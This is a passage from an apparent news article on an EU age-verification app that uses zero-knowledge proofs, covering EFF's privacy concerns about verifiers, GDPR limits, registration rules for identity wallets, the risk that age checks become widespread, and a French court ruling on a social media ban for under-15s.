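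Alexis Hancock, director of engineering at EFF, told Transformer that she would much prefer such proofs to the alternatives, but that "there's no governance" over what a verifier does with the answer. She gave the example of someone who was under 18 last week and now proves to the same company that they are over 18. The company then knows roughly when they were born, as an app can from California's age brackets, and could add this to a profile built from other signals. EFF calls zero-knowledge proofs "not the solution, but a part of one", and wants regulation to stop companies from demanding proof too aggressively.

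The app's designers reply that everyone involved should keep data only as long as it is needed for the age check, and that the system has to comply with the EU's general data protection law. That law restricts what companies may do with personal data, so Hancock's complaint, made in an article about American legislation, is less true in Europe. But the app adds no enforcement. Websites don't have to register before asking for a proof, so nobody has a list of which websites ask or why, and the specification permits websites to save the result.

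The identity wallets should be stricter. Websites will have to register before they can request anything from a wallet, and the wallet will be able to check who is asking. Registration gives regulators a starting point for investigating a company that misuses an answer, but it doesn't prevent the misuse.

The app's ease of use creates a risk that age checks will spread. Most websites don't ask for a passport photo because doing so drives away customers and leaves the company with data it has to protect. A free, quick check that reveals almost nothing removes both deterrents, and the specification already mentions discounts and alcohol sales as possible uses. Adults could end up proving their age far more often than they do now, with little loss of privacy each time, while people without the app are shut out of more places.

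France was one of the seven countries preparing the app when its Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s in August 2026, partly because the ban restricted free expression too much. The Council also held that parliament had failed to include the legal safeguards for private life that the necessary age checks required, according to Inside Privacy.
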